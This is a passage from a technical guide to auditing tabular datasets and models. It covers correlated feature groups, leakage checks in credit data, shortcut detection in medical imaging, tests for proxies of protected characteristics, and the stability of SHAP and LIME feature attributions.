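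Applied to YData's correlation values for the Adult dataset, the method first merges the two education columns, then relationship and sex. Marital status joins relationship and sex at an average correlation of 0.475, and race and native country merge at 0.42. The next merger would be at 0.25, so any cut-off between 0.25 and 0.42 gives the same three groups and leaves seven features on their own. The gap makes this grouping fairly convincing, although it is approximate because the values mix Cramér's V with Spearman correlation.

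The merging rule can change the groups. If the auditor used the strongest single association instead of the average, occupation would join the group containing sex, at an association of 0.43, despite its weak links to relationship and marital status. The audit should state the measure, merging rule and cut-off, and list each group's members and the weakest association between them. Repeating the clustering on random samples of rows would show which groups are stable.

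Features can also be grouped using knowledge of the subject. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of household energy data, where appliances fall into subsystems such as heating, cooling and entertainment. An earlier paper, *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), scores each group as a single unit, so that near-duplicate features don't split the credit or count twice.

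### What collinearity harms

Suppose a model multiplies education number by a and an identical copy of that column by b, then adds the results. Only the sum a + b affects the predictions. Weights of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 1.4 and −1.0 all give the same predictions, but someone reading the last pair might conclude that the second column lowers a person's predicted income. Feature attributions can be ambiguous for the same reason, and a later section tests this.

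Predictions often stay accurate as long as new data have the same correlation structure. If a new supplier recorded the second column one level lower for some people, their scores would not change under the first pair of weights but would rise by 1.0 under the third. A model can therefore pass its original test and fail after a small change in data collection.

In the simulations with different sample sizes, collinearity made the weights less precise but did not bias them. According to the same study, collinearity can greatly magnify bias from other causes, such as measurement errors or a missing variable.

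### Disclosure before deletion

Developers often respond to a high VIF by deleting a feature. The tutorial from SDSU finds that relationship and marital status are heavily collinear in Adult and removes relationship because its meaning is "somewhat difficult to understand". The remaining features then pass the VIF check. But marital status can't replace relationship, which separates never-married people who live as someone's child (3,929 complete rows) from those who don't live with family (4,448). The weight on marital status may also change to reflect some of the deleted feature's effect, so a reader who doesn't know about the deletion could misinterpret that weight.

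Deleting a column can affect a model even when another column matches it exactly. *RAPID* (2026), a study of privacy in synthetic data, drops Adult's education categories as redundant, keeps the numbers, and reports doing so. This loses little for a decision tree, which can split the numbers at any point. A simple linear model could give each category its own effect, but with the numbers it has to treat each step as equal, so going from high-school graduate to some college would have the same effect as going from a professional degree to a doctorate.

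Some correlation among features is unavoidable. *Habitual lifestyle timing explains circadian timing, but daily lifestyle changes do not* (2026) reports a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 6.24 for people's usual wake time, with an interval from 5.77 to 6.76, but keeps the feature because related habits naturally overlap. Publishing the VIF lets readers judge how much the overlap matters.

A developer should therefore disclose the group of correlated features first and interpret them together. If they still want to delete a feature, they can train the model with and without it and report any change in accuracy, overall and for each group of people. Deleting a column such as sex doesn't remove the information about sex in the relationship column, and an auditor may need the sex column to check for bias.

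The case for deleting a column is stronger when it never varies or doesn't describe the person. Adult's survey weight, for example, doesn't describe the person, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) advises against using it as a feature. But the weight is useful for estimating population figures, and applying it changes the share of high earners from 24.1% to 23.9%. A developer should therefore leave the column out of the model but keep it in the dataset.

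## Finding features that reveal the label or a protected group

Leakage, shortcuts and proxies all involve a dependence in the dataset that the system's intended use either lacks or forbids. *Leakage* is information about the label that would not be available when someone uses the system. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in this dataset for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that reveals a protected characteristic such as sex or race. To identify them, an auditor needs to know about the intended use as well as the data.

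### Leakage in credit data

Public loan tables often include columns that lenders filled in after deciding on the loan, such as the amount recovered from a defaulter. A model trained on those columns scores higher in testing than it could in practice, when lenders don't yet have that information.

In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of public credit-default datasets that they screened for leakage. The October 2026 release covers 1.24 million loans, companies and card accounts. The table lists their eight checks. AUC here measures how well a single column ranks defaulters above other borrowers, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

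| Check | A dataset passes if | Example of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature separability | Every numerical column, used alone, has an AUC between 0.05 and 0.95 | A column that repeats the outcome with a little noise |
| Row order | Position in the file has a correlation with the label between −0.1 and 0.1 | A file that lists defaulters first |
| Values unknown at the decision | No column marked as unavailable at that time remains | Amount recovered after default |
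| Surrogate keys | No text or whole-number column has a different value in every row | An account number |
| Divisibility | Whether a number divides by 6, 10 or 12 has an AUC below 0.65 | Loan terms in whole years only for borrowers who repaid |
| Missingness | Whether a value is missing has an AUC between 0.2 and 0.8 | A score missing only for defaulters |
| Pure categories | No category of 30 or more rows has a default rate of at least 90% and includes at least half of all defaults | A label that someone generated with a rule |
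| Raw-file scan | The original file has no unexplained pure categories (a failure gives only a warning) | A labelling rule hidden by a later deletion of columns |

The check for values not yet known at prediction time requires someone to mark when each column became available. It replaced a rule that removed any column with an AUC above 0.95 on its own. In a table from Bondora, a peer-to-peer lender, 31 columns describe what happened after the loan began, and the old rule would have removed only one of them. The other 30 together predict default with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 columns known when the borrower applied. Bondora's estimate of each borrower's risk stays in the table because the company made it at the start of the loan.

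The divisibility check comes from a table of US small-business loans. Loans that ran to term lasted a whole number of years, so their term in months is a multiple of 12. The default rate is 3.6% among loans whose term is a multiple of 12 and 87.7% among the rest. The term column has an AUC of 0.881, so it would pass the single-feature check. Liashkov and colleagues removed it and two columns derived from it.

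Some of the limits are loose. For a yes/no feature, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates in the two groups. If a value were missing for 60% of defaulters and 5% of other borrowers, the AUC would be 0.775 and the dataset would pass the missingness check. Adult would also pass, because its missing values distinguish high earners from low earners with an AUC of 0.48, close to chance. An auditor could use a stricter limit, but would then have to explain more cases in which values are missing for legitimate reasons.

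A check that never flags anything may be broken. Liashkov and colleagues therefore recreate the leak each check should find and confirm that the check flags it. They also run each check on a similar but harmless case that it should not flag. Other auditors could do the same with little effort.

The collection admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven. It rejected four for faults in the data: in two, a feature revealed the label; in one, a rule had generated the label; and in one, someone had shuffled each column separately, which destroyed any relationship between the columns. The other three had licences or competition rules that prohibited this use. A 2026 comparison of credit-risk models included HMEQ, the dataset with the rule-generated label. BeyondArena, a general benchmark for tabular data, has since retired HMEQ because quirks such as number formatting and missing values separated the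 two labels with an AUC of 0.953.

The 19 admitted datasets may still contain kinds of leaks that nobody has thought to test for. The checks also cover only the tables, so they cannot detect whether a model was trained on the test data, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Shortcuts in medical data

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Both the collapsed lung and the drain show up on a chest X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) tested a model trained on a large public X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score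 mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. The model did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

Later work supports the finding. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more confident that a lung had collapsed if the image contained a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition. The models also performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once both groups had the same share of drains. An auditor who looked only at sex could have missed that the drains were the cause.

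Newer kinds of model have the same weakness to varying degrees. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on images paired with text, and five were better at identifying collapsed lungs when the patient had a drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, retrained the final step of one of these models and found a much smaller gap (AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without). But they appear to have compared patients with drains only with each other, so the drain could not help the model tell them apart, and a small gap on this test doesn't rule out a shortcut. Software also produced some of their drain labels, and three of the five images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

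#### How G-AUDIT works

Researchers found the chest drain problem by studying images and errors by hand. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose a more systematic method called G-AUDIT. It requires a list of *attributes*, which are recorded facts about each example such as the hospital, the year or the patient's age. The auditor then takes these steps:

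1. Calculate each attribute's *utility*, which is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. This doesn't require a model.
2. Train models to predict the attribute from the input, such as the image. As in confident learning, each model makes predictions only for examples left out of its training.
3. Calculate the attribute's *detectability*, which is the mutual information between its true and predicted values.
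4. Plot the attributes by utility and detectability. Those that score high on both are possible shortcuts, because they help to predict the label and a model can find them in the input.

To test whether an attribute is detectable, the auditor must also decide whether a disease changes how an image looks. If it does, a model could predict an attribute associated with the disease by recognising the disease. The auditor avoids this by training separate models for patients with and without the disease.

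Separating examples by label can mislead if the inputs cause the label. Suppose disease and injury are unrelated, but each can cause death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so disease and injury appear related. In such cases the auditor should train on all the examples together.

The auditor can also estimate how much harm a shortcut could do. To do this, the auditor adds an artificial mark, such as a watermark, to the examples and gives it the same utility as the suspected attribute. The auditor then trains a model on these examples and tests it on data in which the mark always points to the wrong label. The drop in AUC approximates the worst-case harm from the shortcut.

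Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled as malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, though it has nothing to do with cancer. The models could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The worst-case fall in AUC was about 0.2, even with a utility of only 0.05. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the attributes with the highest scores.

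They also examined 5,201 passages from medical notes that annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three types of language, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes recorded which measurements were missing. A model can use these attributes as shortcuts if hospitals have different rules for ordering tests.

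#### Limits of the method

Utility and detectability have no universal passing thresholds, and Drenkow and colleagues warn that their values are hard to compare across datasets. An auditor can use them to rank attributes within one dataset, but a regulator could not set the same limit for skin images and medical notes.

The method also covers only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drain shortcut automatically, but the X-ray collection had no column for drains, so someone would first have had to label them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate model to identify drains in another large X-ray collection. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) argues that audits should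 not require people to label shortcuts in advance.

Alternatively, auditors can group examples by how a model represents them and look for groups with unusually high error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. Forming the groups didn't require drain labels, but a person still had to work out what distinguished the groups. The method was much less informative on a set of bone X-rays.

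### Testing for proxies

Many developers try to prevent discrimination by removing protected characteristics from a model's inputs. To find out whether the remaining features still reveal a characteristic such as sex, an auditor can train a reference model to predict it from them and test that model on new rows. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) measures the result with the *balanced error rate*:

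balanced error rate = (share of women predicted to be men + share of men predicted to be women) ÷ 2.

In Adult's training set, a rule that uses only the relationship column, labeling husbands as men and everyone else as women, mislabels one woman and 39% of men. Its balanced error rate is 20%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even a balanced error rate close to 50% can matter. Suppose a lender approves 20% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 0.8. Someone who guessed that all approved applicants were men and all rejected applicants were women would be wrong about 20% of women and 75% of men, for a balanced error rate of 47.5%. At these approval rates, features that predict sex only slightly better than chance can produce a ratio at the four-fifths threshold. A legal or technical limit that allowed only harmless levels of predictability would therefore have to be very strict.

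*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses AUC instead. The other features in Adult predict sex with an AUC of 0.935. In a newer census dataset, the AUC for predicting race is 0.682. The difference matters if the labels are biased, because strong proxies let a model apply a bias against one group without a column that identifies the group. When Ceccon and colleagues changed the labels of 20% of high-earning women in Adult's training data to "low income", the gap in sensitivity between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. The same experiment on the newer dataset left the gap between racial groups at 0.05.

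#### Values that reveal a small group

An average over everyone can hide a value that identifies a few people almost perfectly. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, created a feature with one small range in which 91% of people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the whole. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, and its AUC was 0.52. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes checking each value or range separately. For each one, the auditor calculates

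B = share of the group with the value ÷ share of everyone else with the value.

In Adult, B for women is about 1,600 for the value "wife" and 7 for "unmarried". With the limit of 19 that Sharma uses as an illustration, only "wife" is a proxy, but with a limit of 3, both are. Husbands and wives make up 45% of the training set, so this one column reveals the sex of almost half the people with near certainty.

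Using B makes the test equally strict for large and small groups. If the auditor instead flagged any value for which at least 95% of people belonged to the group, the B required would be 19 for a group that makes up half the population but 614 for one that makes up 3%. The auditor must still allow for chance, which is likely to inflate the highest B among many rare values.

US lenders rarely know applicants' race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. According to Sharma, these estimates tend to make a real proxy look weaker than it is, so an auditor who uses them should lower the limit.

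#### Two harmless features that together reveal sex

Checking features one at a time can miss a proxy completely. Suppose a company has 400 employees at two sites:

| Site | Shift | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Day | 100 | 0 |
| North | Night | 0 | 100 |
| South | Day | 0 | 100 |
| South | Night | 100 | 0 |

Each site has 100 women and 100 men, and so does each shift. Each feature on its own therefore has zero correlation and zero mutual information with sex, and B is 1 for every value. But an employee's site and shift together reveal their sex. This pattern is called *exclusive or* because the women are the employees who work at the south site or work days, but not both.

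The result also depends on the reference model. A logistic regression that adds separate effects for site and shift can't do better than guessing, but one that also includes their combination classifies every employee correctly. Ceccon and colleagues used logistic regression to measure proxies in tables, so they could have missed such patterns. An auditor should use at least one model that can combine features, such as an ensemble of decision trees, and check that it finds a planted pattern like the one in site and shift.

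*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) allows for such cases by defining a proxy within a *context*, a condition under which one variable reveals another. Here, shift is a proxy for sex in the context of the north site. By contrast, *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found correlations below 0.1 between sensitive and other attributes, and concluded that correlation could not explain why an attacker was able to infer the sensitive ones. But low pairwise correlations don't rule out the other attributes as the source of the inference, as the employee example shows.

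### What statistics can't decide

Statistics computed from a dataset cannot always distinguish a useful predictor from a feature that reveals the label. Suppose a column in a table of patients is "yes" for 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. The column might record a laboratory result caused by the disease, which would help diagnose new patients, or a treatment that doctors gave after the diagnosis, which would not. If the rest of the table were the same, every statistic would be the same in both cases.

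An auditor has to settle the question with other information. A record of when staff entered each value can reveal leakage, and a doctor may know that the treatment follows the diagnosis. Data from other hospitals can expose a shortcut such as a camera setting, because its relationship to the label is likely to change with the equipment. But doctors use chest drains in most hospitals, so a model could rely on them and still score well on data from other hospitals. In that case, the auditor should compare the model's performance on treated and untreated patients, because the system is supposed to diagnose the untreated ones.

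Proxies also raise the legal and policy question of when a model may use them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rejects people from a postcode area where many earlier borrowers defaulted. If the area's residents mostly belong to one ethnic group, the postcode may both predict default and act as a proxy for ethnicity. Credit scores also differ between demographic groups, but according to Sharma, lenders have reviewed and accepted them. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test in the US for when a proxy is allowed.

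*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that a successful prediction of sex establishes only the potential for proxy discrimination, not that a lending or pricing model uses that information. To measure the extent of proxy discrimination in a particular model, an analyst can fit the model with and without the protected characteristic and compare the weights on the other features. A large change in a feature's weight suggests that it was partly standing in for the characteristic. The US Federal Trade Commission used this logic in 2007 to study credit scores in car insurance. Some auditors use SHAP for a similar purpose, so the stability of its explanations is important.

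### Removing a proxy

Deleting a proxy may not remove all the information about a protected group. If a developer deleted the relationship column from Adult, marital status, occupation and working hours could still help predict sex. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) reviews evidence that excluding variables doesn't guarantee fairness, including a study in which discrimination persisted through combinations of other features. A developer therefore has to repeat the proxy test after each deletion.

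Deleting features can still help. Ceccon and colleagues took the features in the Adult dataset that were most strongly correlated with sex and removed them one by one. As the remaining features became worse at predicting sex, biased labels widened the gap between men and women less.

Many proxies also predict the label, so removing them can make a model less accurate. In 2018 census data from California, Sharma found that about 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the category "some other race", compared with about 12% of everyone. Removing education lowered the AUC of a model that predicted income from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead trained a second model to adjust each person's education value so that it revealed less about race. Depending on the strength of the adjustment, one version of this method kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.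 But the method adjusts one feature at a time and leaves the others unchanged, so combinations of those features can still reveal the group.

Fagan suggests comparing whole models instead of judging features separately. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one whose features have less total power to reveal protected groups, and lawmakers could eventually limit that power. This would avoid a ban on every feature related to race or sex. However, a regulator would have to specify a reference model for measuring that power, one that can detect combinations of features that reveal protected groups.

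## Testing whether explanations are stable

Feature attributions are the scores that SHAP and similar methods give each feature. Lenders can use them to choose the reasons they give rejected applicants, and some auditors use them to look for proxies. Both uses depend on the scores staying much the same if the developer retrained the model. *Explanation fragility* is the degree to which an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed in training. An auditor can measure it by training several reference models on the same data and comparing their explanations.

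### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. Suppose a model uses only education and working hours to predict whether people in Adult are high earners. It gives one woman a 60% probability, while its average for a *background dataset* of other people is 24%. To estimate what the model would predict from her education alone, SHAP keeps her education, fills in the working hours of each person in the background data in turn, and averages the predictions. It does the same for every other combination of features:

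| Features kept from the woman's record | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Education | 40% |
| Working hours | 34% |
| Both | 60% |

Adding education first raises the prediction from 24% to 40%, or 16 percentage points. Adding it after working hours raises the prediction from 34% to 60%, or 26 points. Education's SHAP value is the average of the two, 21 points. Working hours add 10 points when added first and 20 when added second, so their SHAP value is 15 points. The two SHAP values add up to 36 points, the difference between 24% and 60%.

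With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could come. The result for feature i is its *Shapley value*:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features, S runs through every set of the other features, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when SHAP keeps only the features in S. Adult's 14 features form 16,384 sets, so KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, usually samples them. TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly, but only for models made of decision trees. To rank features for a whole model, analysts usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many people.

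LIME creates thousands of altered copies of the woman's record and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear model to the predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation. SHAP's 15 points for working hours compare the woman with the background data, whereas LIME's weight describes how predictions change near her own record.

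Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explanation methods to choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite earlier work in which six methods' explanations of the same predictions had a median rank correlation below 0.5. They recommend that anyone who reports an attribution also report the assumptions behind it.

### What can change an explanation

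Even with a single method, at least five things can change the result:

| What changes | Why the explanation can change |
|---|---|
| Training seed | Many algorithms pick random rows and columns for each tree, or start from random weights, so retraining gives a different model |
| Data sample | Different training rows also give a different model |
| The explainer's own sampling | KernelSHAP tries a random selection of feature sets, and LIME creates random copies |
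| Background data | SHAP compares each person with the average prediction for these rows |
| Feature encoding | Grouping ages into bands, for example, changes the values that the model receives |

An auditor should vary the possible sources of instability one at a time, because the remedies differ. More sampling can steady a noisy explainer but can't help if retraining produces a model that relies on different features. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and a test for accidental changes may miss this.

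### Measures of stability

*Rank correlation* is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the features. It gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as a swap at the bottom. If the rankings from two models of Adult differ only in the order of the top two of the 14 features, their rank correlation is still 0.996, although the main reason for a decision may have changed.

*Top-k overlap* is the number of features on both models' top-k lists divided by the number on at least one list. If two top-three lists share two features, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. This measure ignores order, so swapping the first and second features doesn't change the score. An auditor who cares about the main reason should also report how often the first feature changes.

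The *flip rate* concerns two features at a time. It is the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree on which of the two matters more. If a of M models put education above working hours and the other b put it below,

flip rate = 2ab ÷ [M(M − 1)].

When 30 models split 20 to 10, 200 of the 435 pairs of models disagree, a flip rate of 46%. An even split gives the highest possible rate, 51.7%, with 225 pairs disagreeing. This is slightly above half because no model is paired with itself.

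*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses this definition in some experiments. In others, its "flip rate" is the share of models in the minority, which would be 33% for the same 20-to-10 split. Auditors have to state which definition they use, since a 10% limit is much stricter under the first.

Each model appears in 29 of the 435 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the uncertainty depends on the number of models. If 10 of 30 models are in the minority, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 19% to 51%. If all 30 agree, up to about 11% of further retrainings could still reverse the order. If only five models are trained and all agree, that limit rises to 43%, so a five-model test can find severe instability but can't rule it out.

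### A test with reference models

An auditor could combine these measures in the following test:

1. Fix the dataset version, the encoding, the algorithm and its settings, the explainer, and the people whose predictions it will explain. Publish all of these with the seeds.
2. Train 30 models that differ only in their seed, and check that they are about equally accurate.
3. Explain the same people's predictions with every model, using the same background rows. Rank the features for each person and for each model as a whole.
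4. Calculate the flip rate for every pair of features, and the rank correlation and top-three overlap for every pair of models.
5. Rerun the explainer on one of the models, first with new sampling seeds and then with new background rows.
6. Train another 30 models with a fixed seed, each on a different random sample of the training rows.
7. Repeat the comparison with any other encoding that a developer could reasonably have chosen.

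Flip rates depend partly on whether every model is tested on the same people. Caraker and colleagues tested XGBoost, a popular program for training ensembles of decision trees, on Breast Cancer, a table with 30 measurements of each of 569 tumour samples. When each of 50 models had its own test set, 162 of the 435 pairs of features were unstable, meaning their flip rate was above 10%. The number fell to 102 when all the models shared one test set.

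Step 6 guards against a misleadingly perfect result. The seed has no effect when XGBoost uses every row and column for every tree, so Caraker and colleagues got 50 identical rankings with those settings. But when they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable. A developer who reported only the first result could claim perfect stability for a ranking that would change with the next data update.

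### Changes without retraining

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the effects of the training seed from those of the explainer. To test the explainer, they explained the same predictions five times, each time with a different random draw of 100 background rows. For one neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs, although the model and the borrower were the same. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so about 96% to 97% of the time.

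The result depended heavily on the choice of measure. Hwang and colleagues compared the differences between runs with those between randomly generated explanations. When they measured the overall size of the changes in SHAP values, almost no comparison exceeded this baseline. For the same neural network, between 24% and 49% of comparisons exceeded the baseline when they measured overlap between the top three features, depending on the dataset. A small change in SHAP values can reorder features whose values are similar. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation either.

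An explainer can also be stable without being accurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced random background rows with a summary of the data, the runs agreed much more closely with each other but less with an explanation based on all the training rows. For a decision tree on the borrower data, 89% of comparisons with that fuller explanation exceeded the top-three baseline when the summary was used, compared with 6% for random rows.

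Rankings for a whole model are less sensitive to the explainer's sampling, probably because averaging over many people cancels much of the noise. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on the Breast Cancer dataset. They found that 11% of feature pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. When they retrained the network 20 times, 87% were unstable. A stable overall ranking is therefore weak evidence about the reason given to any one applicant, and the auditor should test individual explanations separately.

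#### Encoding age in Adult

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how the encoding of age affects explanations on the Adult dataset. Patel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and kept it fixed while replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. The six versions used three, five or ten bands, of either equal width or roughly equal population. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2.

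Patel then explained the predictions for 120 people and compared the changes in the explanations with those from rerunning the explainer. In all six versions, the SHAP value of age changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between reruns. LIME's weight for age changed more than it did between reruns in only two versions, because LIME varied much more between reruns. Without this comparison, a reader could have mistaken sampling noise for an effect of the age bands.

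The predicted label changed for no more than 5.8% of people, and the model's overall performance barely fell. The order of the features also hardly changed: the median rank correlation was at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. But some change in the SHAP values was legitimate, because the model received a different age and often gave a slightly different probability.

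Patel found large changes in the numbers and almost none in the rankings. Hwang and colleagues found the reverse when they changed the background rows. An audit that measured changes in only one of the two could miss instability in the other.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Retraining raises a more basic problem, which Caraker and colleagues express as a theorem about three properties of a feature ranking:

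- A *faithful* ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

No ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models rely on a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose a dataset contains education and an exact copy of it, and model A relies mostly on the original while model B relies mostly on the copy. A complete ranking must put one of them first. If it puts the original first, a stable ranking must do the same for model B, but a faithful ranking of model B would put the copy first. Putting the copy first for both models would be unfaithful to model A.

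Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof's logic is simple, as they acknowledge, and doesn't involve correlation, but collinearity can produce the disagreement between models that the proof assumes. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm favours neither, each is equally likely to rank higher. Any fixed order will then contradict half of the models, and more data won't help.

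Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable. If one of two features is clearly more useful, every retrained model may rank it first, and a ranking of the two can then be faithful, stable and complete. An auditor therefore can't tell from the theorem whether a particular dataset has a problem, because that depends on whether the retrained models disagree.

#### Why boosting favours one feature

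In *gradient boosting*, the method behind XGBoost, each new tree corrects the errors that remain after the earlier trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this concentrates SHAP importance on one of several correlated features. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it removes much of the information that both could provide. The remaining errors tend to give the first feature a slight advantage, so later trees keep using it. A small chance difference early in training can therefore lead to a large difference in the features' SHAP values.

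*The Attribution Impossibility* includes a formula for this difference. Let ρ be the correlation between two equally useful features. Once the model has used the first, only a share 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variance is new information. Under the paper's assumptions, in a model with T trees the first feature accounts for T ÷ (2 − ρ²) splits and the second for (1 − ρ²)T ÷ (2 − ρ²). If SHAP values are proportional to the number of splits, then

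SHAP value of the first ÷ SHAP value of the second = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

which is also the variance inflation factor for two features. The formula greatly overstates the effect at high correlations, as simulations in the same paper show:

| Correlation | Ratio from the formula | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, trees three levels deep | Measured, trees six levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
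| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The measured columns give ratios of splits, and SHAP values are only roughly proportional to splits. Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They fit the one-split results better by replacing ρ² with about 0.6ρ², because a single split captures only part of a feature's information. In a random forest, where each tree is trained independently, they expect the ratio to approach 1 as the number of trees grows.

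The ratio also differs from the flip rate. It describes how strongly one model favours one of the features, whereas the ranking flips only if another model favours the other one.

### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard collection for comparing algorithms. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values on the same 500 rows. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common ranking of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20).

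By this test, 52 of the 77 datasets were unstable, or 68%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 77%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. Of eight datasets tested under three settings for the number and depth of the model's trees, four to six were unstable depending on the setting, and only four were unstable under all three.

The survey could miss real instability. If 10% of all possible retrainings would reverse a pair, the chance of seeing at least 3 reversals among 20 models is 32%. If 15% would, the chance is 60%. The paper gives the survey's statistical power as 32% in one place and 60% in another. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound.

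But the survey could also overstate instability. A pair with a true share of 5%, well within the limit, has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable, and the survey counts a whole dataset as unstable if even one pair appears so. With 20 such pairs behaving independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. This could explain part of the high rate among datasets with many features, and it means 68% is an uncertain estimate rather than a lower bound.

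Most rankings in those datasets may still be reliable. In a separate test of 11 datasets, 10 of the 91 feature pairs in Adult (11%) were unstable, compared with 39% in Breast Cancer. An audit that reports the share of unstable pairs and names the features involved is more useful than one that gives a single verdict on the whole dataset.

### Averaging many models

In both papers, Caraker and colleagues address the instability by averaging SHAP values over many separately trained models, a method they call DASH. The developer doesn't have to change the model in use, because the extra models are used only to explain which features the training procedure tends to rely on. Features that are still too close in importance to separate should share a rank.

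In the study of first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues scored methods on how consistent their rankings were between repeated runs. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the usual practice of explaining the single best model scored 0.958. A single very large model scored lower, at 0.938, even though it had about 15,000 trees, roughly as many as the full version of DASH trains across all its models. Averaging separately trained models scored about 0.977. On the Breast Cancer dataset, averaging raised the score from 0.376 to 0.925.

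The full version of DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, and averages up to 30 that use the features in different ways. Retraining with different seeds did equally well on the simulated data and scored 0.063 lower on the Breast Cancer dataset. An auditor could reasonably start with this simpler method.

Caraker and colleagues say that averaging at least 25 models reduces the flip rate to below 1%, but several of their own results show higher rates. In one set of simulations, averaging 25 models lowered the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the Breast Cancer dataset, the order of two size measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", flipped 45% of the time with single models and 30% of the time with averages of 25. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so every such average would have been the same. Their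 formula for how many models to average gives about 120 for this pair.

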